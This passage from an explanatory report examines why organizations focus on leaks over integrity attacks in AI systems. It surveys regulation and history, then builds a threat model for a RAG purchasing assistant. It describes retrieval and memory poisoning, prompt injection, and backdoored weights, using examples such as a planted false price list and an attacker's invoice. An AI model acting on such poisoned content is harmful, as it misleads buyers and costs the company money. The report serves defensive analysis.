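This exemption suits a machine whose behaviour stays the same until somebody redesigns it. A RAG system's answers can change completely when someone changes the corpus, even if the software and model stay the same. New documents would probably not count as a design change, so an exempt system could come to rely on quite different sources without ever falling under Article 15.

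The amendment may also narrow the article for some products. Where EU product-safety law already gives equal or better protection, the Commission can limit how Articles 9 to 15 apply, and it has until August 2027 to specify the cases. AI in machinery moves to the separate law on machines, which the Commission must update with equivalent requirements by August 2028. Neither change is supposed to lower protection.

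Lawmakers still seem interested in attacks on integrity. The amendment's recitals list "vulnerabilities to attacks by third parties" among the risks specific to high-risk AI, along with problems such as bias, inaccuracy and opacity, but do not name leaks. The postponement also doesn't affect Article 55, which has applied since August 2025 and requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them against attack and protect them with adequate cybersecurity. Article 55 could reduce the risk of a backdoor in such a model, but it doesn't cover the documents a customer adds later.

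### Laws that already centre on integrity

Some industries have had binding integrity rules for decades, because a wrong record in them can injure a patient or mislead an investor.

In US health care, the HIPAA Security Rule requires hospitals, insurers and their contractors to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of electronic health information. One of its standards deals only with integrity and requires policies that protect the information from improper alteration or destruction. If a hospital's AI assistant retrieved patient records, the rule would cover an intruder's change to a recorded allergy. Like the GDPR, however, it covers only information about individuals, so it would not protect a general treatment guideline in the same corpus. HIPAA's breach notification rule also defines a breach in terms of acquisition, access, use or disclosure, not alteration.

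US rules on electronic records for medicines come closer to what Clark and Wilson proposed in 1987. Part 11 of the Food and Drug Administration's regulations applies to electronic records that the agency requires companies to keep, such as manufacturing records for a drug. Companies must validate that their systems can detect invalid or altered records. They must also keep a time-stamped log of every entry, change and deletion, and changes must not hide earlier values. Retrieval poisoning would be much easier to trace in a corpus kept to this standard.

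The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 similarly requires managers of companies listed in the US to assess the controls that keep their financial reports reliable, and auditors must check the assessment at larger firms. These controls might still miss the false price list. If a buyer approves an order at €14.20 and the supplier then charges €14.20, the invoice matches the order, and the accounts correctly record what the company paid. Somebody would have to compare the order with the contract to find that the company should have paid €12.40.

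The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. It requires them to protect the availability, authenticity, integrity and confidentiality of all data, not just personal data. Authenticity means that data comes from its supposed source, so this requirement helps against forged documents. A bank that ran a purchasing assistant would therefore have to consider corrupted prices as part of its general security duties, although DORA doesn't mention retrieval poisoning.

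The manufacturer may fall under NIS2, an EU cybersecurity directive that member states implement through their own laws. It covers medium-sized and large companies in listed sectors, including makers of machinery, vehicles and electronics. NIS2 defines an incident as an event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or services, again without restricting it to personal data. Companies must manage these risks and report significant incidents. One inflated price would probably not be significant, because the criteria are severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage to others. A covered manufacturer would still have to manage the risk before any incident occurred.

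### Guidance that names the attacks

Official guidance is much more specific about AI. In May 2025 the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA published joint guidance on AI data security with agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the UK. It covers the data used to train and run AI systems. The three main risks it describes are an unreliable data supply chain, maliciously modified data, and drift, in which data gradually stops matching the conditions a model works in. All three are integrity problems in the broad sense. The agencies recommend tracking provenance, using checksums to detect changes, and authenticating revisions with digital signatures. They also recommend encryption and access controls, which help prevent leaks.

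NIST's taxonomy of attacks, described earlier, gives integrity equal standing with availability and privacy. In December 2025, NIST also published a preliminary draft of a Cyber AI Profile, which applies its Cybersecurity Framework to AI. The draft covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and protecting against attackers who use AI. Poisoned data would fall under the first of these. Many companies already use the framework, so they can add the profile to it instead of starting a separate programme for AI.

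The UK government published a voluntary code of practice for the cybersecurity of AI in January 2025. It lists data poisoning and indirect prompt injection among the risks that distinguish AI from other software. Developers who follow it document where their data came from and publish checksums for the model components they release, which would help a company that downloads an open-weight model. ETSI, a European standards organization, based a 2025 technical specification and a later European standard on the code. The standard is also voluntary, but buyers can require it in a contract, as GSA did with the safeguards in its clause.

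### Have regulators missed integrity?

Regulators address integrity, but their most specific advice on AI is in the documents with the least legal force. The table compares how the main laws and guidance documents would treat the false price list.

| Instrument | Names poisoning of AI data? | Binding? | Would the manufacturer have to guard against the false price list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | no | yes | no, because the price is not personal data |
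| AI Act, Article 15 | yes, for training data and models | from December 2027 at the earliest | no, because purchasing is not a high-risk use |
| DORA | no | yes | no, because it covers only the financial sector |
| NIS2 | no | yes, through national laws | in general terms, if the manufacturer is in a listed sector |
| Joint guidance and UK code | yes | no | only if the manufacturer chooses to follow them |

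Part of this gap is defensible. Privacy law exists to protect people from what organizations do with their data, and a leak of customer records mostly hurts the customers. When a company believes a false price, it bears most of the loss itself, so it already has a financial reason to check. Lawmakers usually leave businesses to manage such losses, and a supplier who plants a false price may be guilty of fraud even if no AI rule applies.

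The argument is weaker when a corrupted document can hurt someone else. If an attacker changes a pressure limit in a machine's manual and an AI maintenance assistant repeats the wrong limit, the technician may be injured. The GDPR doesn't cover the manual, and Article 15 of the AI Act would apply only if the assistant counted as high-risk. Workplace safety law would probably hold the employer responsible for the accident, but it wouldn't explicitly require the employer to check who can edit the manual.

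## Why do organizations think of leaks first?

Organizations probably think of leaks first because leaks become public and managers have to respond, while planted information usually stays hidden. Since 2003, US laws requiring companies to tell people about breaches have strengthened this effect. Military doctrine, how companies divide work, the security market and Samsung's 2023 leak into ChatGPT may also contribute, but the evidence for them is weaker. Whether attention to leaks reduces attention to integrity is unknown.

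Managers put leaks first among the security risks of generative AI, and they tend to expect wrong answers to be accidents. Most of the explanations below address only the first habit.

### A doctrine built for military secrets

In the late 1960s, US military agencies began to share computers among many users, some of whom had no clearance to see secrets. The Air Force's Military Airlift Command, for example, ran mostly unclassified cargo and passenger flights but occasionally had to classify a mission. It wanted one computer that could handle both. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) traces how this need shaped the Orange Book, the Defense Department's criteria for rating commercial computer systems.

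The department published the Orange Book in August 1983. Ratings ran from D, the lowest, to A1, the highest. From class B1 upwards, a system had to enforce rules like Bell and LaPadula's, which stop secrets from reaching people without clearance. According to the National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991), many commercial users thought this emphasis on preventing disclosure was excessive. The criteria paid too little attention to integrity and auditing, and gave only weak support to separation of duty, the bookkeeping rule that no one can complete a sensitive transaction alone. Manufacturers also got no credit for features beyond the criteria, so the ratings gave them little reason to add integrity controls.

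Few companies adopted the strictest part of the doctrine, so it may not have taught a generation of engineers to equate security with secrecy. Lipner, who reviewed the Orange Book before publication, writes that by 1990 it was clear that commercial customers did not want its mandatory secrecy controls. Twelve evaluations had ended in a C2 rating, which did not require those controls, and only three products had reached B1. An international scheme later replaced the Orange Book.

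Officials did not ignore integrity for long either. NIST records that the centre that ran the Orange Book evaluations also co-sponsored the 1987 workshop on integrity that followed Clark and Wilson's paper. A second workshop followed in January 1989, according to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Data Integrity* (1989). The Orange Book, which dates from 1983, also can't explain why concern about leaks rose so sharply in the World Economic Forum's 2026 survey.

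### Laws that made leaks public

California enacted the first US state law on breach notification in 2002, effective 2003. By January 2026, all 50 states and the District of Columbia had such laws, according to Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Data Breach Notification Laws* (2026). If a thief steals a laptop full of customer records, the company typically has to write to those customers. Reporters hear about the letters, and directors ask questions. The legal scholar Jane Winn describes a "tidal wave" of notices that showed the public for the first time how poor many companies' security was.

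The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, explains that the laws mainly aimed to warn people about identity theft and financial fraud. They therefore define personal information by what a thief would need, such as a name together with a Social Security number, so an organization doesn't have to send a letter about a false price in a supplier's file.

Interviews support the idea that publicity changed companies' priorities. For *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground*, Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed US chief privacy officers whom their peers had named as leaders in the field. Their later study, *Privacy in Europe* (2013), draws on those interviews to explain that notification laws turned "previously unnoticeable corporate lapses into press events". The resulting attention reached company boards.

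Germany had required companies to appoint data protection officers for decades. The officers Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed there said the requirement had often given them some influence, but that they gained their current authority only when publicity, penalties and breaches threatened companies' reputations. The requirement had not changed, which suggests that publicity made much of the difference.

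The effects of publicity varied by country. In Germany, works councils, which represent employees, responded to news of breaches by pressing for better practices. In Spain, unions and consumer groups used breaches to pursue wider grievances, and companies regarded this as manipulation. The study relies on what leading companies said about themselves. It also can't isolate the effect of notification laws in the US, because a more active Federal Trade Commission, growing media interest and a new privacy profession emerged at around the same time.

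*The Efficacy of Cybersecurity Regulation* (Thaw, 2014) reports interviews with nine security chiefs at large US organizations in 2008 and 2009. Five of them named breach notification laws as an important influence on their work, although the interviewers had not asked about those laws. In a separate study of seven security officers, quoted in *Security-Breach Notification Laws* (Schneier, 2007), some circulated news of other companies' breaches to their staff with "lessons learned". A leak at one company could therefore change priorities at many others.

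Solove and Hartzog (2022) think data security law focuses too much on breaches. In passages from *Breached!* that Solove selected, they write that the law "places the breach at the center of everything". They say it punishes the company that lost the data, does too little to prevent breaches, and overlooks others who contributed, such as firms that accept a Social Security number as proof of identity. Because they criticize how the law handles leaks and don't argue that it neglects altered data, they support only part of the case that the law made companies overlook integrity.

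Notification laws also can't explain why companies worry about source code and negotiated prices, which aren't personal data. The wording of the law can't be the whole reason for the focus on leaks either, because the GDPR covers breaches of integrity too. Nearly all the breaches reported in France still involve a loss of confidentiality, but companies can report only the breaches they notice.

### A boundary to watch and a victim to complain

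Leaks are easier to notice than integrity attacks because leaked data has to cross a boundary. Software can scan outgoing messages for card numbers, source code or the word "confidential" without checking whether the contents are true. It could detect that the purchasing assistant's price of €14.20 is false only by comparing it with the contract price of €12.40. A company with a reliable source for that price could have used it in the first place.

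A leak of customer data also has victims outside the company, who can complain to regulators, reporters and courts. Their complaints can get the company's attention even if they fail. According to Solove and Hartzog, courts have often dismissed lawsuits over breaches because judges struggled to identify the harm, but the lawsuits still made breaches more expensive. When the manufacturer overpays for a part, it is the only victim, and it doesn't know it has lost anything.

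This explanation also accounts for the second habit. A manager who sees a wrong answer has no sign that anyone caused it, and has probably seen models make similar mistakes on their own. But the explanation rests more on reasoning than on measurement, and companies do sometimes guard against errors that nobody can see. Double-entry bookkeeping, for example, records every transaction twice so that a mismatch can reveal a mistake or a fraud. Companies built that check because money was at stake and auditors demanded it. Companies can therefore protect integrity without a visible boundary, although it is harder.

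### Separate owners

Companies often divide responsibility for data among several departments. A privacy office handles personal data, a security team handles intruders, and the departments that use the data are supposed to keep it accurate. All three could miss a planted price list, because it contains no personal data, nobody broke in, and the purchasing department may assume that the IT department checks what the AI assistant reads.

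By contrast, companies employ people whose job is to ask about leaks of personal data. One US privacy officer told Bamberger and Mulligan that the company had twenty people working only on privacy and another 300 who dealt with it inside business units. Another company made project managers pass privacy "checkpoints" and answer questions about how they would use personal information. An AI project at such a company would probably face questions about leaks before anyone had written any code.

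Solove and Hartzog also criticize the separation of privacy from security, which they say has led organizations to treat data security mainly as an IT problem. But divided responsibility can't be the whole explanation, because preventing leaks also involves several departments. In Computerworld's *IBM exec on breach notification, data security*, IBM's chief privacy officer said that reducing the risks of holding personal information required security, technology, legal, audit and marketing staff to work together. Companies coordinate that work because somebody leads it. The question is therefore whether anyone is responsible for the contents of a RAG corpus. Bamberger and Mulligan's interviews don't cover this, because they took place years before companies used such systems.

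### What security companies sell

Suppliers can sell protection against leaks as a clear product, and encryption is the best example. IAPP's *US State Breach Notification Chart* shows that many state laws don't require a notice if the lost data was encrypted and the thief didn't get the key. A company that buys encryption can therefore avoid sending thousands of letters. One security chief in Thaw's study had 40,000 laptops encrypted "in a very short period of time". Private hosting has a similar appeal because the buyer can point to the server where the data stays. Suppliers have no product that lets them promise as simply that every document in a corpus is true.

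It is less clear that sellers created the concern, and the Orange Book's history suggests they can't easily do so. The US government spent years encouraging manufacturers to build highly secure systems, but Digital Equipment cancelled its own in 1990 because too few customers wanted it. Encryption sold well after the law gave companies a reason to buy it.

Some security companies sell defences against prompt injection, so they also have an interest in promoting fears about integrity attacks. If marketing alone determined what managers worried about, poisoned data would probably rank higher. Marketing seems more likely to reinforce an existing concern than to start one.

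### Samsung and ChatGPT

In spring 2023, Samsung found that engineers had put confidential material into ChatGPT. *Samsung bans AI chatbots after leak* (Jo, 2023) reports three cases in Samsung's chip division. On 1 May the company told staff in one of its largest divisions that it was banning generative AI tools. According to Bloomberg Law's *Samsung Bans Staff’s AI Use After Spotting ChatGPT Data Leak* (2023), Samsung worried that the data was now on outside servers, would be hard to retrieve or delete, and might reach other users. Fortune (2023) reported that employees who broke the rules could lose their jobs.

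The Samsung story is easy to remember and repeat because it involves a famous company, a mistake any office worker could make, and an obvious remedy. Samsung was also reportedly building its own tools for translation, summaries and software development, which links the leak to the case for in-house AI. The story was still circulating more than three years later. *Samsung Data Leak Caused by Employee Use of Generative AI Tools* (2026), an AI-written entry in the OECD's incident monitor, presents it as a lesson about unregulated use of AI at work. There is no equally familiar story about a named company losing money to an integrity attack on AI.

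But companies were worried about leaks before the Samsung incident. Amazon had warned employees in January 2023 not to upload confidential information to such services, according to another report by Fortune (2023). Apple restricted ChatGPT and GitHub's Copilot in May, and several large banks reportedly banned staff from using ChatGPT. These companies had a straightforward reason, because OpenAI said at the time that it used customers' prompts to train its models. The timing of the Samsung incident also doesn't fit the World Economic Forum's results, because concern about leaks rose sharply only in the 2026 survey. The incident probably gave people a vivid example of a risk they already had good reason to take seriously.

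### Schneier's three eras

The security specialist Bruce Schneier offers a broader explanation in his 2025 essay *The Age of Integrity*. He writes that each period of the internet's history has emphasized a different property. In the 1960s, the internet's designers set out to keep a network available even when parts of it failed. Later the main question became how to keep data private when leaks are common, and he thinks the next is how to keep data correct on a network where corruption is common. He argues that most attacks on AI systems are attacks on integrity, including prompt injection and stickers that make a driverless car misread a road sign.

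Schneier made the same case at the RSA Conference, a large security industry meeting, on 25 March 2026. SC Media's *RSAC 2026* (2026) summarizes the talk as follows:

| Period | Main purpose | Property emphasized |
|---|---|---|
| Web 1.0, the dot-com era | putting everything online quickly | availability |
| Web 2.0, the present | – | confidentiality, through encryption, access controls and privacy |
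| Web 3.0, the future | decentralized systems driven by AI | integrity |

The table leaves the purpose of Web 2.0 blank because the article doesn't give one, but social networks and online shops that collect personal data would fit. The pattern then suggests that people worry most about whichever failure would do the most damage to what they currently use computers for. That failure is a leak if computers mainly store personal data, but it may be a false input if AI agents place orders and control machines.

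This fits the history of the public web better than the history of computing. The US military made confidentiality its main concern in the late 1960s, long before the web, and businesses had cared about correct records for even longer. The properties also didn't develop separately. Evron's *Are AI Agents Compromised By Design?* quotes an essay in which Schneier and Barath Raghavan name authenticated encryption as the technique that solved confidentiality. But authenticated encryption also protects integrity, because it detects whether anyone has changed a message.

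Another possible reason for the neglect, also from the talk, is that people take older methods of protecting integrity for granted. Many of these methods, such as checksums, date from the 1960s and 1970s, and they work so reliably that few managers ever see a computer corrupt a file. Someone used to this might assume that safely stored data is also true, even though a false price list can pass a checksum. This explanation is plausible, but neither the essay nor the talk offers data on what companies paid attention to in each period. Schneier's account is more useful as a prediction that concern about integrity will grow as agents become common.

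### Does attention to leaks crowd out integrity?

Thinking of leaks first might not make companies do less about integrity. "Crowding out" is the stronger claim that companies would do more about integrity if they worried less about leaks, and it requires their attention to be limited. The economist Herbert Simon argued in 1971 that information uses up the attention of the people who receive it, so attention becomes scarce when information is plentiful. In 1997 the management scholar William Ocasio built a theory of the firm on this idea. In it, managers act on the issues they notice, and a company's rules, meetings and job descriptions determine much of what they notice.

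When attention is scarce, work on leaks can crowd out other security work, but a company can hire more people. Suppose a security team has 100 working days a month, and a new notification law adds 30 days of work on leaks. The invented figures below show three possible results.

| Days spent on | Before the law | Fixed budget | Larger budget | Larger budget, shared tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaks only | 40 | 70 | 70 | 60 |
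| Leaks and integrity together | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Integrity only | 20 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Other work | 40 | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 130 | 130 |

Work on leaks crowds out work on integrity attacks only in the case with the fixed budget. Leaks take up most of the team's time in all three cases, so researchers could not tell which case applies from a survey showing that managers are preoccupied with leaks.

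Thaw's interviews contain the best direct evidence for crowding out. A security chief at a large healthcare organization described building up defences against increasingly sophisticated network attacks after September 2001. Notification laws then "reversed the whole direction", and the investment moved "essentially to crypto", meaning encryption. Staff encrypted data without much thought about whether anyone used the data. Thaw compares the result to locking a bank's vault door and leaving the back window open.

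This is one person's account from 2008 or 2009. Network attacks in general lost attention, and these can lead to leaks as well as tampering. The interviews also suggest that the form of a law matters. Security chiefs in health care and finance liked rules that let them decide which threats to tackle, such as the HIPAA Security Rule. The notification laws offered a specific way to avoid a penalty, which led organizations to spend money on encryption.

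Thaw also analysed breaches of personal data reported between 2000 and 2010. Organizations subject to both flexible security rules and notification laws prevented breaches better than those subject to only one. That result doesn't show whether integrity suffered, because a company that stopped every leak but ignored tampering would have had no breaches to report.

### Two rival explanations

Privacy work may instead help integrity. The seven security officers in the study that Schneier quoted in 2007 said notification laws had empowered them to introduce access controls, auditing and encryption. Some of these measures also help against tampering. Solove and Hartzog similarly argue that good data security is almost impossible without a strong commitment to privacy.

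How much this would help the manufacturer depends on the measure:

| Privacy measure | Likely effect on the false price list |
|---|---|
| Inventory of data | reveals that the assistant reads supplier uploads, if the inventory covers more than personal data |
| Access controls | keep outsiders from editing contracts, but still let suppliers upload files |
| Audit logs | show which account uploaded the €14.20 price, and when |
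| Encryption of stored files | none, because the system decrypts the file before the assistant reads it |
| Deletion of old data | could remove an earlier price list that shows €12.40 |

The benefits are uneven. Encryption, which notification laws encouraged most, does the least to protect integrity here. Solove and Hartzog also want companies to keep only the data they need. This limits the damage from a leak, but it can destroy records that would show that another record is false.

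The other rival explanation is that integrity attacks on AI are newer, so companies are still catching up. Integrity itself is an old concern, and the 1987 workshop was almost forty years ago. But retrieval-augmented generation dates only from 2020, and Zou and colleagues introduced PoisonedRAG in 2024. Managers may need several more years to learn about such attacks, however much they worry about leaks.

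The World Economic Forum's figures give this explanation some support. Respondents could choose only one answer, yet the shares who chose leaks and the technical security of AI systems both rose in 2026. If concern about leaks were crowding out concern about the AI systems themselves, the share who chose technical security should have fallen. But that option covers much more than integrity, and survey answers don't show how companies spend their time or money.

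### How to tell them apart

The three explanations make different predictions about what companies do:

| | Crowding out | Catching up | Privacy work helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity work after a leak scandal or a new privacy law | falls | doesn't change because of it | rises |
| Companies with strong privacy programmes, compared with otherwise similar companies | detect fewer planted documents | detect about as many | detect more |

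A researcher could test the first row by recording how security teams divide their time before and after a new privacy law, and comparing them with teams the law doesn't affect. US notification laws spread from state to state, and small companies with customers in only one state would make a better test of their effect than national companies. The laws generally protect a state's residents wherever the company is based, so a national company had to deal with California's law almost from the start.

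Testing the second row would require an experiment. With permission, researchers could plant a harmless false document in the corpora of several dozen companies and record which companies noticed. They would have to compare companies of similar size and wealth, because a company that can afford a large privacy office can probably also afford better security.

Neither Thaw nor Bamberger and Mulligan collected data of this kind. Thaw's interviews come closest because they describe money moving from one kind of defence to another, but they took place more than a decade before RAG systems existed. The evidence so far supports the claim that leaks get attention first, but not that integrity would get more attention if leaks got less.

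## What changes when a threat model includes integrity?

A threat model that includes integrity covers sources that contain no secrets, such as safety certificates and web pages, because someone could use them to mislead the system. It also leads to different controls. For the purchasing assistant, the most useful ones would limit which sources can set a price and record where every passage came from. These controls take time and block some legitimate work, and a few conflict with privacy rules.

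### What the assistant reads

OWASP's *AI Security Overview* suggests diagramming how data, instructions and actions flow through a system before choosing defences. The next step is to work out, for each threat, whether it applies in theory, how it could happen in practice, and what harm it would do.

The manufacturer can start with a list of everything its assistant reads. A threat model that covers only leaks would record just what each source might reveal, as in the second column below. Including integrity adds the other columns.

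| Source | Leak-only version | Who can change it | What depends on it | What an attacker gains | How the company could notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed contracts | negotiated prices leak | legal department | agreed prices | a higher price | compare with the signed original |
| Supplier price lists | rivals' prices leak | any registered supplier | prices on draft orders | a higher price | compare with the contract |
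| Safety certificates | **row missing** | any registered supplier | who may supply a part | orders it doesn't qualify for | ask the issuing body |
| Web pages | **row missing** | anyone with a website | whether a delivery term is normal | better terms | compare with an unrelated source |
| The assistant's notes | buyers' plans leak | the assistant, after reading any other source | which checks buyers skip | a way past those checks | trace each note to its source |
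| Search index | someone reconstructs documents from it | IT staff, indexing software | which passages the model sees | a hidden or promoted document | rebuild the index and compare |
| Model weights | **row missing** | the developer, or whoever uploaded the copy | every answer | lasting favour for one supplier | checksum, though it can't reveal an original backdoor |
| Standing instructions | internal rules leak | IT staff | every answer | the same | review a log of changes |

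The three missing rows contain nothing the company needs to hide. Suppliers show their certificates to any customer, and anyone can read the web pages or download the weights. The leak-only version includes the price lists only as something a rival might read. A company working from it would restrict access to the lists without checking whether the prices were correct.

The index has its own row because, as OWASP points out, someone who can write to it can change what the retriever finds without editing any document. The table leaves out buyers' questions because, although a dishonest buyer could use them to mislead the assistant, there are simpler ways for that buyer to favour a supplier.

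A threat model that covers only leaks can also lead a company to dismiss prompt injection when it still matters. In OWASP's example, a company is concerned only that an AI agent might leak data. If the agent can't send data to an attacker, prompt injection remains theoretical and the company doesn't need to address it. That reasoning is correct for leaks but, as with EchoLeak, blocking outgoing data wouldn't stop hidden instructions from producing false answers.

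### Ranking the rows

A simple way to rank the rows is to estimate a yearly loss for each:

expected yearly loss = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × loss per success

Every number below is invented. In the false price list example, the company buys 1,000 parts a month, overpays €1.80 on each, and notices after ten months, so one successful attack costs it €18,000. The table includes a leak for comparison.

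| Event | Attempts per year | Chance of success | Loss per success (€) | Expected yearly loss (€) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiated prices leak | 0.2 | 50% | 300,000 | 30,000 |
| False safety certificate | 0.2 | 30% | 400,000 | 24,000 |
| False price list | 2 | 30% | 18,000 | 10,800 |
| False note in memory | 0.5 | 20% | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Tampered weights | 0.01 | 50% | 500,000 | 2,500 |
| Altered contract | 0.05 | 50% | 60,000 | 1,500 |
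| Misleading web page | 5 | 5% | 5,000 | 1,250 |
| Altered index | 0.02 | 50% | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Altered standing instructions | 0.01 | 50% | 100,000 | 500 |

With these numbers, the leak is still the largest loss, so including integrity doesn't necessarily lower the ranking of leaks. The second-largest loss is in a row that the leak-only version lacks.

The order could easily change. If suppliers tried a false certificate once in twenty years instead of once in five, its expected loss would fall to €6,000, below those of the price list and the note. Nobody has good data on such attempts, so the company has to estimate their likelihood from the factors OWASP lists, which include the attacker's access, motive and risk of getting caught. A registered supplier has easy access and a clear motive, but could lose a customer if caught. The company mostly needs the ranking to separate the top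 four events from the rest, and it is good enough for that.

### Trust labels

A false price list can succeed because the assistant gives it the same standing as a contract. A trust label records how far the company relies on a source. The manufacturer could use three levels:

- Level 3: signed contracts, standing instructions and the company's own list of approved suppliers
- Level 2: files that suppliers upload
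- Level 1: web pages

Software attaches the label to every passage and carries it over to anything the assistant produces from that passage. Text based on several sources gets the lowest of their levels:

level(text) = min(level(*s₁*), …, level(*sₙ*))

The text may trigger an action only if its level is at least as high as the action requires. Answering a question might require level 1, recommending a supplier level 2, and setting the price on an order level 3. The assistant could still show a buyer the €14.20 from the supplier's upload, along with its source, but could not put that price on an order.

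This is Biba's integrity policy applied to actions. *SoK* (2025), a review of security research on AI agents, treats a similar rule as testable by developers: low-trust information must not drive high-stakes actions. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes a version that has only two labels, trusted and untrusted, and always allows actions without serious consequences. Companies can already buy a similar feature, announced in Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), that gives every piece of content one label for integrity and another for confidentiality.

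Labels matter most when an assistant has a memory. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent on Monday to save the details of an invoice that contains an attacker's account number. On Tuesday the user asks the agent to pay "the invoice we discussed yesterday". The agent can follow the user's plan exactly and still pay the attacker, even if the invoice contains no hidden instruction. The paper's system keeps the original label on stored data, so Monday's invoice is still untrusted on Tuesday.

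The main drawback, which Biba conceded in 1977, is what researchers call label creep. If the assistant reads a contract and a web page for the same question, its answer drops to level 1 and can't set a price, even if the price came from the contract. Girrens and Wang measured its effect on AgentDojo, a standard set of tasks for agents. With labels enforced, one type of prompt injection never succeeded, but the share of tasks the agent completed when not under attack fell from 53% to 29%. This was mainly because the checks rejected plans that used outside data for sensitive actions, which much ordinary office work requires.

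### Letting some untrusted data through

A company can reduce this drawback by making narrow exceptions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes endorsement, which means treating selected untrusted data as trusted for one defined purpose. The purchasing department might endorse a supplier's delivery dates but not its prices.

Another approach is to take the sensitive value from a source other than the untrusted content. *Trident* (2026) gives the example of an agent handling a caterer's email that contains an invoice and says the caterer's bank details have changed. In Trident's design, the model that plans the agent's actions never reads the email. A second model reads it but has no permission to act, and can pass the planner only limited answers, such as yes or no. A third model writes the rules for the task before the email is opened. Ordinary software then checks every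 action. The email can influence which supplier gets paid, but the account number comes from the company's own records.

The payment amount is harder to protect in that example because no trusted record contains it. Trident therefore sets a cap of $5,000. A cap would do little for the manufacturer, since an order at €14.20 a part looks as reasonable as one at €12.40. But the manufacturer's contract is a trusted record of the price, and software could copy the price from it onto every draft order, whatever the assistant answered.

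*Trident* reports that the system, while under attack, completed 54% to 74% of the tasks in a new benchmark, depending on the model. The benchmark has 45 tasks that depend on untrusted content. No tested attack succeeded when a person approved the unusual actions. The system's developers wrote the benchmark, so other tasks might give different results.

### Checks on documents and answers

Labels show who could have written a document, but not whether it is true. The manufacturer therefore also needs checks when documents arrive. New supplier files could wait in a holding area until software has compared their prices with the contracts. For each file it accepts, the company would record:

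- who uploaded it, and when
- who approved it, and for what purpose
- a checksum of the approved version
- its trust label

Every answer should show which passages it used and which documents they came from. OWASP warns that without that link, a company may be unable to discover afterwards that a poisoned document influenced an answer. The process should also stop when a check on a document breaks, because if the assistant skips the check instead, an attacker can get a document through by breaking it.

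For important facts, the company needs a second source that the attacker can't also write to. Two uploads from one supplier count as a single source, however different they look. The company needs to confirm a safety certificate with the body that issued it, using contact details from somewhere other than the certificate.

Planted test questions can catch what these checks miss. Staff could verify contract prices for the 300 parts on which the company spends most, then have software ask the assistant about 30 of them each night, in the words buyers normally use, so that each part is tested every ten days. If the assistant answered €14.20 for a part with a verified price of €12.40, someone would investigate the next morning. The method works only for questions whose answers the company already knows, so it would miss a false price for any part outside the 300.

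Some attacks will get past all of this, so OWASP advises companies to assume that prompt injection can still happen and to limit the damage. The assistant should be able to draft an order but not send it, add a supplier, or change a bank account. The approval screen should show the buyer the exact order, the contract price beside the proposed one, and the source of each.

### Why deleting the document isn't enough

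Even after the company finds and deletes the false price list, the assistant could keep giving the false price of €14.20. The index already contains passages from the list, and the price may also be in a cached answer, a note the assistant saved, or a summary of the supplier's terms.

In *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this with secrets rather than false facts. They hid random codes in long chat histories, had an agent summarize the chats into its memory, and then tried several ways of deleting the codes. When they deleted only the original text, they could still recover a code from the summaries in about 20% of cases, about as often as when they deleted nothing. Every method that also dealt with the summaries reduced this to zero. The deletion test used only 50 histories. A false price could survive in a summary in the same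 way.

The problem is worse when a system draws conclusions from its documents. In *Keep Your Receipts*, Choudhary (2026) had a model build a network of facts from 300 medical abstracts, including 61 that journals had retracted. Before any clean-up, 32.2% of searches returned contaminated material. Deleting the facts taken directly from the retracted abstracts lowered this only to 28.0%, because most of the contamination was in conclusions and summaries based on those facts.

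Choudhary's remedy is to have the model record, for each item it creates, which sets of sources would be enough to support it. An item survives a deletion if at least one of its sets contains nothing deleted. In the purchasing assistant's memory, this might look as follows:

| Note | Sets of sources that would support it | After the company deletes the upload |
|---|---|---|
| "The part costs €14.20" | {upload} | delete |
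| "This supplier sells the part" | {contract} or {upload} | keep |

These records can be wrong because the model writes them. When it listed sources for a whole summary, about two-thirds of the records Choudhary checked were wrong, nearly always because they kept something that should have been removed. When it wrote a separate record for each sentence, 88% to 100% were right.

Starting again from approved documents is simpler for a plain index, because software that splits and indexes the same files in the same way will produce the same index. But a model that writes summaries produces different ones each time. Two of Choudhary's networks, built from identical abstracts, differed in 29,475 items, while leaving out the retracted abstracts changed only 6,248. Comparing a rebuilt network with the old one therefore couldn't show what the retracted abstracts had changed.

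Other tests are more encouraging about simple cases. In *MemPoison* (2026), deleting the poisoned entry from an agent's memory restored correct behaviour more than 90% of the time, but the researchers knew which entry to delete. *MemSecBench* (2026) found that the hardest part of repairing a memory was removing the bad entries while keeping the good ones. *memorywire* (2026), which partly tested its developers' own product, reports that keeping provenance records and being able to restore an earlier state worked best, while software that looked for suspicious content scored 0.036 on a scale where doing nothing scores zero. In that study, no automatic method could remove a malicious instruction from an otherwise useful entry without affecting the rest of the memory, so a person had to review those entries.

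Few systems are ready for this kind of repair. *Lightfoot* (2026) reviewed 17 open-source programs for RAG systems that organize documents as a network of facts. Five could delete a single document, but none had documentation or tests showing whether the result matched a network that had never contained it. Only 27 of the 435 works on agents with lasting memory in *Always-On Agents* (2026) offered any way to restore an earlier state.

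For the manufacturer, recovery from the false price list would take five steps:

1. Stop the assistant from drafting orders, and preserve the logs.
2. Use the provenance records to find every passage, cached answer, summary and note that came from the file.
3. Delete or correct them, and rebuild the index from approved documents.
4. Ask the test questions again, including one about the affected part.
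5. Find every order placed at €14.20 and ask the supplier for the money back.

The fifth step is easy to forget because the assistant is already working correctly by then. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) argues that a repair should count as complete only when it covers everything found to have come from the bad source, not just the item somebody first reported.

### Conflicts with privacy controls

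Privacy controls often require deleting the records needed to trace a planted answer. Under zero data retention, an AI supplier keeps no prompts or answers after processing a request. If the customer keeps no copy either, nobody can find out which passages led to the €14.20 answer.

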